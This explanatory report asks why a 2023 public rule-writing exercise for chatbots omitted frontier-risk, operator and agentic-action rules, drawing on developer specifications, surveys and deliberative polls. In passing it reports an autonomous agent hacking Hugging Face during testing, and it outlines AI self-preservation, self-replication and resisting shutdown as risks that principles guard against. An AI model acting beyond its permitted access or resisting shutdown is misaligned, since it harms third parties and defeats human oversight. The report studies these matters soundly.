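# Why public exercises on AI behavior leave out frontier-risk, operator and agentic-action rules: three explanations compared

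## What the public was asked, and what its principles left out

Companies that build conversational AI write documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. These documents cover topics ranging from tone and honesty to which requests a model should refuse, and the companies train their models to follow them.

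In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public input into AI, invited about a thousand American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Two years later OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, as its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. The 2023 list has many principles on truthfulness, fairness and good manners, but little on catastrophic risk. It has no rule for ranking the instructions of the company that made the AI, the business that deploys it and the person using it, and none on what an AI may do when it acts in the world instead of writing a reply. OpenAI's current Model Spec has rules on all of these.

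The reason for the gap matters to anyone who wants such exercises to guide AI companies. If people considered the missing topics but cared more about others, a company could fairly treat the list of principles as the public's ranking. But if nobody raised those topics, the list isn't evidence of what people think about them.

### Three kinds of rule in a developer's document

A frontier-risk provision is a rule aimed at catastrophic harm, such as a model helping with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, or an AI slipping out of human control. OpenAI puts such rules among its hard rules, which neither users nor businesses can switch off. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the hard rules as mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, violate laws, or undermine the ranking of instructions.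 For example, if a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard rule overrides the request. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, adding explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction of the model, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The bomb example concerns misuse by a person, while the oversight guidance concerns control over the AI itself.

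An operator is a business or developer that builds a product on a company's model and gives the model standing instructions. OpenAI calls these customers "developers". If a bank builds an assistant and tells it to discuss only banking, and a customer then asks it for a bedtime story, the model cannot follow both instructions. An operator-hierarchy provision determines whose instruction prevails, and OpenAI's version is the Chain of Command. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the levels of authority, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root contains the parts of the Model Spec that nobody can override in any conversation. Guideline contains defaults such as tone, which the model may drop in response to a hint. The bank's instruction therefore outranks the customer's request, and Root outranks both.

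The October 2026 revision kept this arrangement. In Infobae's summary, OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within what room remains. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the changes and also found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

An agentic-action provision governs what an AI may do through tools, accounts or other systems, such as booking a flight rather than just recommending one. OpenAI introduced two principles of this kind in September 2025. One limits the model to a scope of autonomy that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, much as a contract limits a consultant to listed tasks and costs. Under the other, the model should control and communicate side effects, which includes minimizing irreversible actions, disclosing them, and preferring reversible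 approaches. For example, an assistant tidying a mailbox would prefer archiving old messages to deleting them.

In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI kept the side-effects principle but made it user-level, so users can explicitly override it. thezvi regrets the change and calls it a demotion from Root. The change may make little practical difference, since users could already authorize a lot.

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI sets rules of action, according to thezvi, who thinks the October revision widened the contrast if anything. A text about character is harder to compare with a list of short principles, so the Model Spec is the simpler yardstick here, although the best-documented public exercise was Anthropic's.

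### The exercise of 2023

That exercise is called Collective Constitutional AI. It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a company writes its principles as short instructions for choosing between two possible replies, typically in the form "Choose the response that is more X." The organizers wanted to replace the company's principles with the public's, train a model on them, and examine the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account, and Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both the public's list and Anthropic's own.

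The organizers recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people with no familiarity with generative AI. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The organizers also told participants that a team of AI researchers wanted its AI to behave in line with the public's values, and that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. In its own account, CIP also describes the question as being about the behavior people wanted from an "LLM chat agent" (LLM stands for large language model).

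Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for collecting opinions from large groups. Polis shows a person short statements one at a time, and the person agrees, disagrees or passes. People can also add statements for others to vote on. The organizers slightly changed the standard setup by requiring each participant to cast at least 30 votes, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer, before adding one. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, and it also meant that people read a fair number of statements, including some seed statements from the organizers, before writing their own.

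Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, little more than one statement per person. With so few statements each, the list records whatever came to mind first or still seemed to be missing after 30 votes. It is poor evidence about subjects that participants would have raised third or fourth.

Seventy-five principles remained after the organizers moderated the statements, applied a vote threshold and merged similar ones. They reworded each principle to fit the training method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Most of the 75 concern what a reply contains or how it sounds. Several call for accuracy, and several more for balance on disputed questions. Others favor replies that are clear and concise, accommodate people with disabilities, or ask for clarification when the user's question is unclear. Odder ones include a principle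 favoring the response that is "least scary" and another favoring the one with the least jealousy towards humans.

Anthropic's own list at the time had 58 principles and drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice in trust and safety, and principles proposed by other organizations. Huang and colleagues put the overlap between the two lists at roughly 50%. They estimated this by hand, tagging each principle with a one- or two-word summary, such as "objectivity", looking for matches, and discussing the borderline cases. Such a count measures how many concepts the lists share, but not how much space each concept takes up or how much anyone cares about it.

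Huang and colleagues point out that the public list emphasizes objectivity and impartiality, addresses accessibility, uses mostly original wording, and tends to describe good behavior, while Anthropic's list more often describes bad behavior. They do not mention catastrophic risk, operators or actions among the differences. A reader can find that gap by comparing the two lists in light of later documents.

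The tests of the finished models would not have exposed the omission either. The organizers trained one model on each list and compared the two on language and math questions, social bias, political opinions, and conversations that human raters judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models did about equally well on language and math, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions. These results are useful for judging whether public input makes a model worse, but the tests include no case in which a business and its customer give conflicting instructions or in which a model uses a tool.

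### Frontier risk: thin, but present

The public's list does contain principles about the danger AI poses to humanity. Principle 7 favors the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." Principle 24 favors the one "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity." Principle 75, the last on the list, favors the response that "most respects human autonomy." It is the vaguest of the three and might equally be about responses that sound pushy.

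Anthropic's list, by contrast, has fifteen consecutive principles on the risks of AI, numbers 44 to 58. Some address the overall danger, for instance by favoring the response that poses less existential risk to the human race. Others favor responses that suggest the AI puts humanity's good above its own interests or wants humans to stay in control. Principle 50 favors responses that show less concern with "self-improvement, self-preservation, and self-replication", and principle 57 favors those that show a preference for avoiding unnecessary capabilities and powers. Principle 58 discourages implying that an AI cares whether its identity persists.

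By simple count, about a quarter of Anthropic's list concerns risks from AI that has aims of its own, compared with 4% of the public's list. This count exaggerates the gap because Anthropic's list contains many near-duplicates (principles 44, 45 and 55 are nearly the same question), whereas the organizers deliberately merged duplicates in the public's list. Public principle 7 alone combines three separate statements about AI ruling or controlling people. Without the repeats, Anthropic's fifteen principles on these risks contain perhaps seven ideas, and the public's list has some counterpart for about half of them. For example, Huang and colleagues pair Anthropic's principle 49, on desiring only the good of humanity, with public principle 9, on contributing to the good of humans.

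Principle 24 joins two statements. The organizers adapted one of them, about not acting in a way that might threaten humanity, from Anthropic's list and used it as a seed statement, so its acceptance shows that the public endorsed the idea, not that they raised it. The other, that the AI should not wish to eradicate humans, does not appear among the seeds, and neither do the statements behind principle 7. So at least a few participants raised the danger in their own words, although other people's statements may have prompted them.

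After these corrections, the lists differ less in the worry they express than in how much detail they give. The public's principles concern an outcome in which AI rules or kills people. Anthropic's also concern traits that could lead to that outcome, such as an AI's wish to keep itself running, copy itself, or gather powers it doesn't need. Nothing in the public's list corresponds to these traits. The nearest principle in wording, number 63, favors responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", but it treats improvement as a virtue. Participants may have lacked the relevant theory, or a person who had written "AI should not rule human" may have seen no need to add the mechanism.

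The two lists hardly differ on misuse. Neither has a principle about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or about attacks on computer systems. Both have general principles against violence and illegal acts, and the public's principle 66 rules out advice on how to carry out unlawful acts, which would cover the man with the bomb. Neither list has a separate, stricter rule for catastrophic misuse. Such a rule could also appear outside a behavior document. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that model behavior alone cannot mitigate every risk from AI, and OpenAI handles the most dangerous capabilities in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework.

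### Operators and actions: missing from both lists

The public's list mentions users, other people and humanity, but never a business that stands between the AI company and the user. The closest it comes is principle 22, which favors responses that are not easily led astray from rules "through tricks, such as claiming training mode". Under that principle, the rules should hold when a user tries to get around them, but it doesn't cover who may set the rules or what happens when two legitimate parties want different things.

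Anthropic's 2023 list has no operator hierarchy either. Principle 51 favors a preference for being obedient and principle 56 a preference for humans being in control, but neither specifies which humans, or in what order of priority. The training method is a likely reason. According to Huang and colleagues, the models learned helpfulness from human feedback, and the principles were applied to replies to a set of harmful prompts, where a rule about whose instructions prevail would have had little effect. The organizers also did not try to rank the principles, let alone the people giving instructions, and left trade-offs between principles to the model.

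Anthropic's list takes the opposite approach to actions from today's documents. Its principle 20 favors the response least likely to imply that the AI has a body, or that it "can or will take actions in the world other than writing a response." For a 2023 chatbot this was a matter of honesty, because any claim to have phoned a restaurant would have been false. The public's list has no such principle, and none that regulates actions. Its principle 32, which echoes Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, favors the response least likely to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. One could stretch it to cover an AI with access to someone's accounts, but it does not address permission, cost or reversibility.

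The form of the principles probably made both kinds of rule less likely, no matter who was writing. Each principle is used to pick the better of two replies, and a rule such as "Ask before you spend the user's money" is awkward, though possible, to express as a preference between two pieces of text.

### Documents from different years

The public's list has three gaps when compared with the Model Spec of October 2026. When it is compared with Anthropic's list from the same year as the public's, only the gap on frontier risk remains, and that is a difference of degree. Some of today's gap therefore comes from comparing an old public list with newer developer documents.

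The dates support this. OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024, after the public exercise had ended. The two agentic principles and the current order of authority both date from September 12, 2025, and OpenAI linked the agentic principles to the release of ChatGPT Agent and its models' move beyond chat. OpenAI says it usually aims to keep the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and that it adds rules when new capabilities and products, such as autonomous agents, require them. Under that policy, a 2023 document would have contained little about agents even if OpenAI had written it.

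The October 2026 revision also followed growing scrutiny after OpenAI disclosed that during testing an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's release note on the revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions judgment in unfamiliar situations and staying faithful to human direction and oversight. The 2023 participants had no comparable incident to consider, and neither did Anthropic when it wrote its list.

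This makes it harder to attribute the missing rules on operators and actions to public ignorance, because Anthropic's staff had as much technical background as anyone and their list lacks the same two kinds of provision. However, Anthropic may have dealt with operators elsewhere in its training or policies, in which case their omission from one list shows little about what its staff had considered. The comparison over time also runs from Anthropic's list to OpenAI's document, so some of the change may reflect the different company rather than the later date. Even so, if the public left out operators because it lacked expertise, the same omission from the experts' list still needs explaining.

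The table sets the three documents side by side.

| Kind of provision | Public's list, 2023 | Anthropic's list, 2023 | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | Partly present: AI ruling or threatening humanity; nothing specific on mass-casualty weapons | Present on AI risk and control (principles 44–58); nothing specific on mass-casualty weapons | Present |
| Operator hierarchy | Absent; principle 22, on tricks, comes nearest | Absent | Present |
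| Agentic action | Absent | Absent; principle 20 disfavors implying that the AI can act | Present |

This report compares three accounts of why the public's principles left out rules on frontier risk, operators and agentic actions. The priorities account is that other things matter more to people. The expertise account is that people lack the technical background to think of such rules or to judge them. The prompt account is that people wrote rules for chatbot conversations because the question, the examples and the test cases were about chatbot conversations.

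## The case that people care about other things

According to the priorities account, the public's list reflects what people care about. People could propose any rule, and they asked for accuracy, balance, respect and accessibility. They also largely agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues measured division as 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed with a statement, so 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split. The median statement scored 0.25. A statement would get that score if, for example, 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed.

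Organizers who get an answer this clear should hesitate to explain it away. Anyone can say after a consultation that people would have answered differently had they known more, and whoever can overrule the answers on that ground ends up making the decision. AI companies already pay specialists to think about mass-casualty weapons. They consult the public to find out what the specialists overlook, which seems to have included accessibility, since Anthropic's own list had no specific focus on it. On this view, a public list without frontier-risk rules reflects a sensible division of labor.

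As an argument about respect for participants, this is hard to fault, but it depends on the factual claim that people left the missing rules out because they ranked them lower. The list alone cannot establish that, so the claim needs support from other evidence about what people worry about.

### Concerns in people's own words

The most useful surveys let people answer in their own words. In June 2025 the American polling organization Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). In a random half of the sample, Pew asked the 1,515 people who gave such a rating for "the main reason" behind it. It then sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

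The most common theme, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Most of those answers said AI makes people dependent or lazy. Damage to accurate information followed at 18%, then human control of AI at 17%, misuse such as scams and hacking at 11%, and job loss at 9%. The margin of error for a group this size is about three points, so the order of themes with similar percentages means little.

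The detailed results from Pew Research Center (2025) split the control category into people who wrote about AI taking over (9%) and people who wrote about there being no control over AI (8%). The second group may include people with a different worry. One man Pew quotes under this heading thought society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a complaint about governments. The 9% is therefore the better figure for concern about an AI escaping human control. Pew asked the question only of people who saw high risks, so that 9% is roughly 5% of all adults.

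*What 81,000 people want from AI*, a much larger study by Anthropic, reports open-ended interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, held over one week in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and Claude also classified the answers. The top concern was unreliability, such as invented facts and fake citations, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. The news site DIGIT lists the next two as the decline of people's thinking skills (16.3%) and governance (14.7%). Existential risk came up in 6.7% of interviews, according to the website AI Native Landscape. The site advises treating the percentages as rough indications because one company's model did both the interviewing and the classifying.

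Both studies support the priorities account. People asked for accuracy in 2023, and two years later a different and far more international group complained about inaccuracy more than anything else. The 6.7% is stronger evidence than Pew's 9%, because Pew asked for a main reason, whereas the interviewees could raise as many worries as they liked, raised 2.3 on average, and were asked follow-up questions. Regular users of Claude have surely heard more about AI than most people, so ignorance of the idea probably doesn't explain why the other 93% didn't raise it.

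One reservation is that people who volunteer to talk about a product they use will talk about the product, and those trying to get work done will complain about unreliability. Another is that the autonomy category includes AI making decisions without oversight, which is close to the subject of agentic-action provisions. So at least one subject missing from the 2023 list may rank fairly high among people who use AI in 2025. Also, neither study asked for rules, and someone can worry about a danger to society without thinking that a sentence in a chatbot's instructions would help.

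### Mention, agreement and choice

The priorities account often treats three different measurements as one. Spontaneous mention measures what people raise without being shown it, endorsement measures whether they agree with a statement someone else supplied, and priority under scarcity measures which item they pick when they must give up another. "People care about other things" is a claim about priority, but the evidence for it nearly always measures spontaneous mention.

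Answers to open questions can understate how much Americans worry about job loss. In Pew's open question, 9% mentioned it, the same share that mentioned AI taking over. But when Anthropic (2026) showed a list of 20 possible harms to 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, in a survey that the polling company YouGov ran in November and December 2025, 64% said they were worried about job loss. It was the most common worry nationally and in every state. In a later poll, reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 71% of adults said they expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

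The same thing happens within a single survey. Pew's 2025 questionnaire also asked everyone how concerned they were that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, and 51% were extremely or very concerned. In the open question, 22% of those who rated the risks high mentioned dependence or laziness. That is about 13% of all adults.

Even that 22% is not quite spontaneous. In Pew Research Center's listed order, the question about losing abilities comes directly before the ratings of benefits and risks. Earlier questions ask whether people can tell AI-made content from human work and how much control they have over AI in their lives. Abilities, information and control are also the three leading themes in the open answers, so Pew's questions may have brought them to mind. None of the listed questions before the ratings mentions an AI takeover, job loss or crime, so the figures for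 those three better reflect what people raise unaided.

Concern about an AI "going rogue" follows the pattern too. Anthropic reports that Americans cited it less often than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. But each harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents, and only job loss, dependence and misinformation worried more than half. So between a quarter and a half were worried about a rogue AI, several times the share of Claude users who raised existential risk unprompted. The ratio is rough because the samples and concepts differ. Anthropic also used a low threshold, counting anyone who chose 2 or more on a five-point scale as worried.

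| Concern | Raised in people's own words | Agreed with when shown | Chosen over other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI | 22% of adults who rate the risks high, Pew Research Center | 51% highly concerned, Pew Research Center; 56% worried, Anthropic | No figure |
| Job loss | 9% of adults who rate the risks high, Pew Research Center; 22.3% of Claude users (jobs and economy), Anthropic | 64% worried, Anthropic | 21%, RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) |
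| AI takeover or existential risk | 9% of adults who rate the risks high, Pew Research Center; 6.7% of Claude users, AI Native Landscape | Between 25% and 50% worried about AI "going rogue", Anthropic | No figure |

The priorities account depends on the last column, which has only one figure. That figure also shows how much a forced ranking depends on the options listed. In the February 2026 poll reported by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI and 24% named blackouts, together more than half the answers. Both ranked ahead of job loss. Eight months earlier, when Pew let people answer in their own words, 2% mentioned the environment, and Pew had no category for power bills. Electricity may have become bigger news in between. Still, a forced ranking can put first a subject that almost nobody volunteers, and it leaves out any subject the pollster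 didn't list.

Anthropic's survey comes closest to a ranking that includes safety. Anthropic asked what should happen for AI to be developed in humanity's interest and let people choose three answers. Of the respondents, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% prioritizing safety over growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing development for safety. "Safety" here could mean anything from preventing bioweapons to protecting children from upsetting chatbots, so the 44% doesn't show support for frontier-risk provisions specifically. But it is some evidence against the idea that people rank safety low when made to choose.

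The popular answers were also about what courts and companies should do, which suggests another reading of the 2023 list. People may care a great deal about catastrophic risk but see no reason to put it in a chatbot's rules because they think of it as a matter for the law. None of these surveys tests that reading.

### A list without a budget

The 2023 exercise didn't limit how many rules participants could propose. A rule about weapons would not have displaced a rule about politeness, and participants had no reason to hold back a rule they thought only moderately useful. Their omissions therefore don't reveal priorities the way a household's spending does, where money spent on rent and food can't also go to concerts.

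Omitting a rule is weaker evidence that people consider it a low priority when adding it takes almost no effort. Suppose people add a rule whenever its value to them exceeds the effort of typing it. They would then list even minor concerns, provided they thought of them. Caring less about a rule than about honesty would not be a reason to leave it off a list with room for both. The omitted rules would mostly be ones that nobody thought of, that seemed already covered, or that people considered useless or harmful.

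The voting did not supply the missing ranking, because participants had no way to say that one rule mattered ten times as much as another. The organizers chose statements using group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the estimated probabilities of agreement in each of the two opinion groups. If 90% of each group mildly agreed with a statement, it scored 0.81, above the effective cut-off of 0.723. If 80% of each group agreed, it scored 0.64 and was excluded, even if many of those people thought it was the most important rule.

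Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted all statements equally, although some principles probably matter more to people than others. They limited the final list to 95 distinct ideas, the number they counted in Anthropic's list, but they used the score to choose those ideas, and no participant had to give up one rule to keep another. They also did not analyze which statements drew the most "pass" votes. That analysis might have helped to separate subjects people were unsure about from those on which they had a firm view.

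A defender of the priorities account can reply that adding a rule still took effort. Participants averaged 34 votes and about one statement each, so most probably stopped soon after the 30 votes they had to cast before adding anything. Someone who will write only one statement has to choose one subject over others, even if the only limit is their own patience.

That is a fair point, and it supports part of the inference. People presumably did not use their one sentence on something they thought trivial. But after 30 votes, they may well have written about whatever still seemed to be missing. A participant who cared above all that AI should not threaten humanity could click "agree" on the seed statement that already covered it, then write about something else. For any subject the early statements covered, the exercise would understate how many people had it foremost in mind.

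People's first answers are an unreliable guide to their priorities. Many of the Claude users began by saying they wanted AI to make them more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them, other answers emerged. For example, a wish to automate email turned out to be a wish for more time with family. Someone who types a single sentence into a web form gets no follow-up question.

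### When silence is informative

A better defense of the priorities account is that people tend to think about what matters to them, even when nothing forces them to choose between subjects. A parent asked about almost any new technology will soon bring up children. If a subject doesn't occur to any of a thousand people who are trying to write rules for an AI, that is some evidence that they care little about it.

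How strongly people's silence about a problem suggests that they don't care about it depends on whether they knew of it, since nobody mentions a problem they have never encountered or heard of, however much they would care if they had. The wording of the question also affects what people mention. When Anthropic asked Claude users "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", 9.4% wanted mainly to solve large social problems such as disease and poverty. When it asked the general public to pick three hopes from a list of 17, 48% picked curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's. Part of the difference comes from the samples and the list, but "for you" presumably also led people to think about their own lives.

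The argument from attention holds up fairly well for frontier risk, at least for the idea of machines turning on people. That idea has been familiar from fiction for generations, and the 2023 participants had no trouble expressing it. In 2025, one adult in twenty gave an AI takeover as a reason for concern. If the share was similar in 2023, about 50 of the 1,002 participants would have had it in mind. A public that ranks takeover as one worry among several would produce roughly this list, in which the danger appears in a few principles but does not dominate.

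The same can't be said of the more specific frontier-risk rules. Few people outside the field have come across the idea that an AI might copy itself or resist being switched off as a step toward some other goal. Catastrophic misuse falls in between. The bad uses people named in Pew's open answers tended to be scams, hacking and crime, but when Anthropic included terrorism on its list, more people were worried about it than about a rogue AI. People seem to recognize the danger when they see it but seldom bring it up first, so counting mentions alone would miss their concern.

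The public's silence about operators is almost no evidence of whether people care about operator rules. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 49% said they use AI chatbots. The most used were ChatGPT (44%), Gemini (24%) and Copilot (17%). Someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone is usually dealing directly with the company that made the model, with no other business giving it instructions. People do meet operators when they contact a bank or a shop, but they don't see the business's instructions to the model. If a bank's assistant refuses a request, the customer can't tell whether the bank or the AI company is responsible.

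People do react to businesses' use of AI when someone describes it to them. In 2025 Pew Research Center asked half its sample to imagine learning that a helpful customer service agent was a chatbot. Of those asked, 41% said they would feel worse about the experience, and 53% said it would make no difference. The question covered disclosure but not whose instructions the chatbot should follow when the business and the customer disagree. People can hardly rank that problem low if they don't know it exists.

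Agentic actions were almost as remote in 2023, when 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The screened participants in the public exercise probably had more experience with chatbots than most adults, but the chatbots they knew mostly wrote text. Participants who proposed no rule about spending a user's money had little reason to think a chatbot could do so.

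By 2026 people have had more contact with AI, though much of it is still conversation. Searching for information was the most common use in the February survey, at 42% of adults, and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. None of the nine uses that Gottfried and colleagues report specifically involves letting a chatbot act through a person's accounts. Yet many people already have a view on handing over decisions. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% said AI would never reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them, 13% said it would, and 33% were unsure. A year earlier, 63% had said never and 23% had been unsure. Opinion on this subject, at least, is still changing, so a list from 2023 is a poor guide to how much people would now care about such rules.

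## The case that people lack the technical background

According to the expertise account, the public's list lacks some rules because they depend on facts most people never learn about how companies build and sell AI.

To propose an operator rule, a participant has to know that a business can build on another company's model and give it standing instructions that the customer may never see. They also have to realize that these instructions can conflict with a customer's request, and that a written rule can settle the conflict in advance. Each of these points is easy to explain, but few people would work out all of them on their own.

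To understand an agentic rule, a participant has to know that a model can use tools and log in to accounts, that it may take many steps between user messages, and that some of those steps are irreversible. The outcome in frontier risk is familiar from fiction, but to understand how it could happen, a participant has to know the argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't reach the goal after it is shut down.

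This explanation can hold even if many people have some of the technical background. Suppose, using invented rates, that 60% of participants know that a business can build on another company's model, and that half of those remaining get through each of the next three steps. That leaves 7.5%, or about 75 of the 1,002 people in the 2023 exercise. If one in twenty of those 75 used their one statement on operators, the exercise would have collected about four such statements, and some of them might have failed the vote.

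"Lack of expertise" can mean three things. A person may never think of a rule, in which case showing it to them may be enough. They may not understand the rule when they see it, in which case they need an explanation. Or they may understand it but need help writing it in a form a company could use. A company that wants to know what the public thinks about operators has a serious problem only if people still can't judge the rule after a fair explanation.

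### Who got into the 2023 exercise

The organizers screened people with two questions, which Huang and colleagues print in full. One asked which topics the person had discussed with friends or family in the last month, with options including generative AI, the economy, TikTok and the 2024 elections. The other asked what news articles they had read in the last four months. Only people who chose generative AI both times were invited. A pilot without this screen drew more spam, even though the organizers had tried other ways of educating participants about the topic.

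The pilots suggest that people need some exposure to AI before they can contribute usefully. But the spam may have come from people who didn't know what a chatbot is, or from survey panel members who knew but were bored. The screening questions would remove many people in both groups, so the pilot results don't show whether the problem was lack of knowledge or lack of interest.

The screen also means the list came from people who paid more attention to AI than most. Huang and colleagues assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of a product is a much lower bar than having recently discussed and read about AI. If a fairly attentive group still left out operators and actions, general unfamiliarity with AI can't be the whole explanation.

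This doesn't rule out the expertise account, because neither question tests understanding. Someone can talk about ChatGPT every week without learning that businesses write instructions for models. Principle 22 on the public's list, which is about resisting tricks, suggests that participants were familiar with the ways people talk chatbots out of their rules. Participants may have known mainly about what users can see. Users can try such tricks and share screenshots of the results, but they usually can't see a business's instructions.

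For communities with little exposure to generative AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more extensive education about what the systems can and can't do. This is sensible, but they did not test whether it would change the list. Testing that requires comparing people's views with and without the information.

### Two ways to measure the effect of information

One method is the deliberative poll, in which organizers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The briefing includes options and their trade-offs because the poll is meant to show what people think once they have weighed an issue. James Fishkin of Stanford University began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

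A change between the two surveys doesn't prove that the briefing caused it. News can shift opinion in the meantime, and people may answer differently simply because they have seen the questions before. Organizers therefore give the same two surveys to a control group that gets no briefing and takes part in no discussion. They estimate the effect by subtracting one change from the other:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

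The other method is statistical and doesn't require an event. Researchers take an ordinary survey that includes a knowledge test and model how opinion varies with knowledge among people of similar age, education, income and so on. They then use the model to predict what each respondent would say if they had a top score on the test, and average the predictions. In the 1990s the political scientist Larry Bartels used this method to study votes in American presidential elections, and Scott Althaus applied it to opinions on policy.

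For example, suppose 30% of parents score high on a test about AI, and 80% of those parents want an assistant to ask before it spends money, compared with 60% of the other parents. Actual support among parents is 66%. The estimate of informed support is 80%, which assumes that the other parents would want this at the same rate if they knew as much. That assumption can be wrong if people read about AI because they already fear it, since their views would then explain their knowledge. The method also needs enough people who know the relevant fact. If hardly anyone in the sample knows that businesses give models standing instructions, the researchers have almost no informed answers to use.

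### Meta's chatbot forum

In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots, which it called a Community Forum, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, plus 1,108 people in control groups. Over a weekend, participants discussed 38 proposals in small video groups and asked panels of experts questions.

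Participants also took a five-question test before and after the event. The briefing materials contained every answer.

| Share answering correctly, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using AI chatbots | 39.8% → 45.2% | 40.2% → 45.1% | 59.8% → 63.0% | 69.1% → 76.0% |
| Challenges of using them | 23.1% → 26.3% | 30.8% → 43.4% | 33.4% → 46.6% | 51.2% → 63.4% |
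| How they work | 38.2% → 36.5% | 43.9% → 49.4% | 40.5% → 46.8% | 29.5% → 37.3% |
| What "hallucinations" are | 25.3% → 32.7% | 39.5% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 49.6% |
| What data language models train on | 22.9% → 27.3% | 27.7% → 41.3% | 12.9% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |

The average American participant went from about two correct answers to two and a half. On the questions with a single correct answer, the gains came with fewer "don't know" responses, so Chang and colleagues think people were mostly learning something new rather than correcting a mistaken belief. The table covers participants only, and some of the gain may come from taking the same test twice.

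These scores support the premise of the expertise account. Even after the briefing, little more than a third of the Americans picked an accurate definition of how chatbots work. The sample was probably better informed than the general public, since about 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, far above the share of all American adults at the time. But none of the five questions concerns a business's instructions, access to accounts or catastrophic misuse, so the test can't show how many people lacked the specific facts behind the missing rules.

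The test is also three years old. Chatbot use has grown a lot since then, and many people have presumably picked up some of this knowledge. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, which announced a 2025 forum on AI agents, described a significant gap between the technology and the public's understanding of it. The organizers gave this gap as their reason for holding the forum but offered no measurement of it.

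The expertise account also depends on information changing what people want. In Meta's forum, information had some effect. Participants used a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) to rate a proposal that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service even if the person isn't informed. American participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15, and the share opposed rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. The control group's rating also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77, without any briefing. That leaves about 0.6 of the 0.96-point fall attributable to the event.

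Chang and colleagues compare how participants' and controls' opinions changed on 36 proposals in each country. They report statistically significant differences for seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. That is 30 of 144 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about seven. Only two of the effects exceeded one point on the 10-point scale. So information changed some opinions, usually modestly, and on most proposals any effect was too small for groups of this size to detect.

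| Proposal and country | Participants | Control group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user, United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60, significant |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them, United States | 6.98 → 7.50 | 7.49 → 7.50 | +0.51, significant |
| Task-based chatbot should not answer questions outside its task, United States | 6.55 → 6.90 | 6.42 → 6.64 | +0.13, not significant |
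| Task-based chatbot should not answer questions outside its task, Spain | 5.75 → 6.56 | 6.09 → 6.29 | +0.61, significant |

Some of the significant effects also deserve caution. On the proposal about past conversations that users can delete, American participants started half a point below the control group and finished level with it. The briefing may have persuaded them, or they may have moved toward the general view for other reasons. Both groups came from people who had expressed interest in attending, which makes the comparison fairer, but only about 40% of the invited Americans took part. In Germany, the two groups already differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event began.

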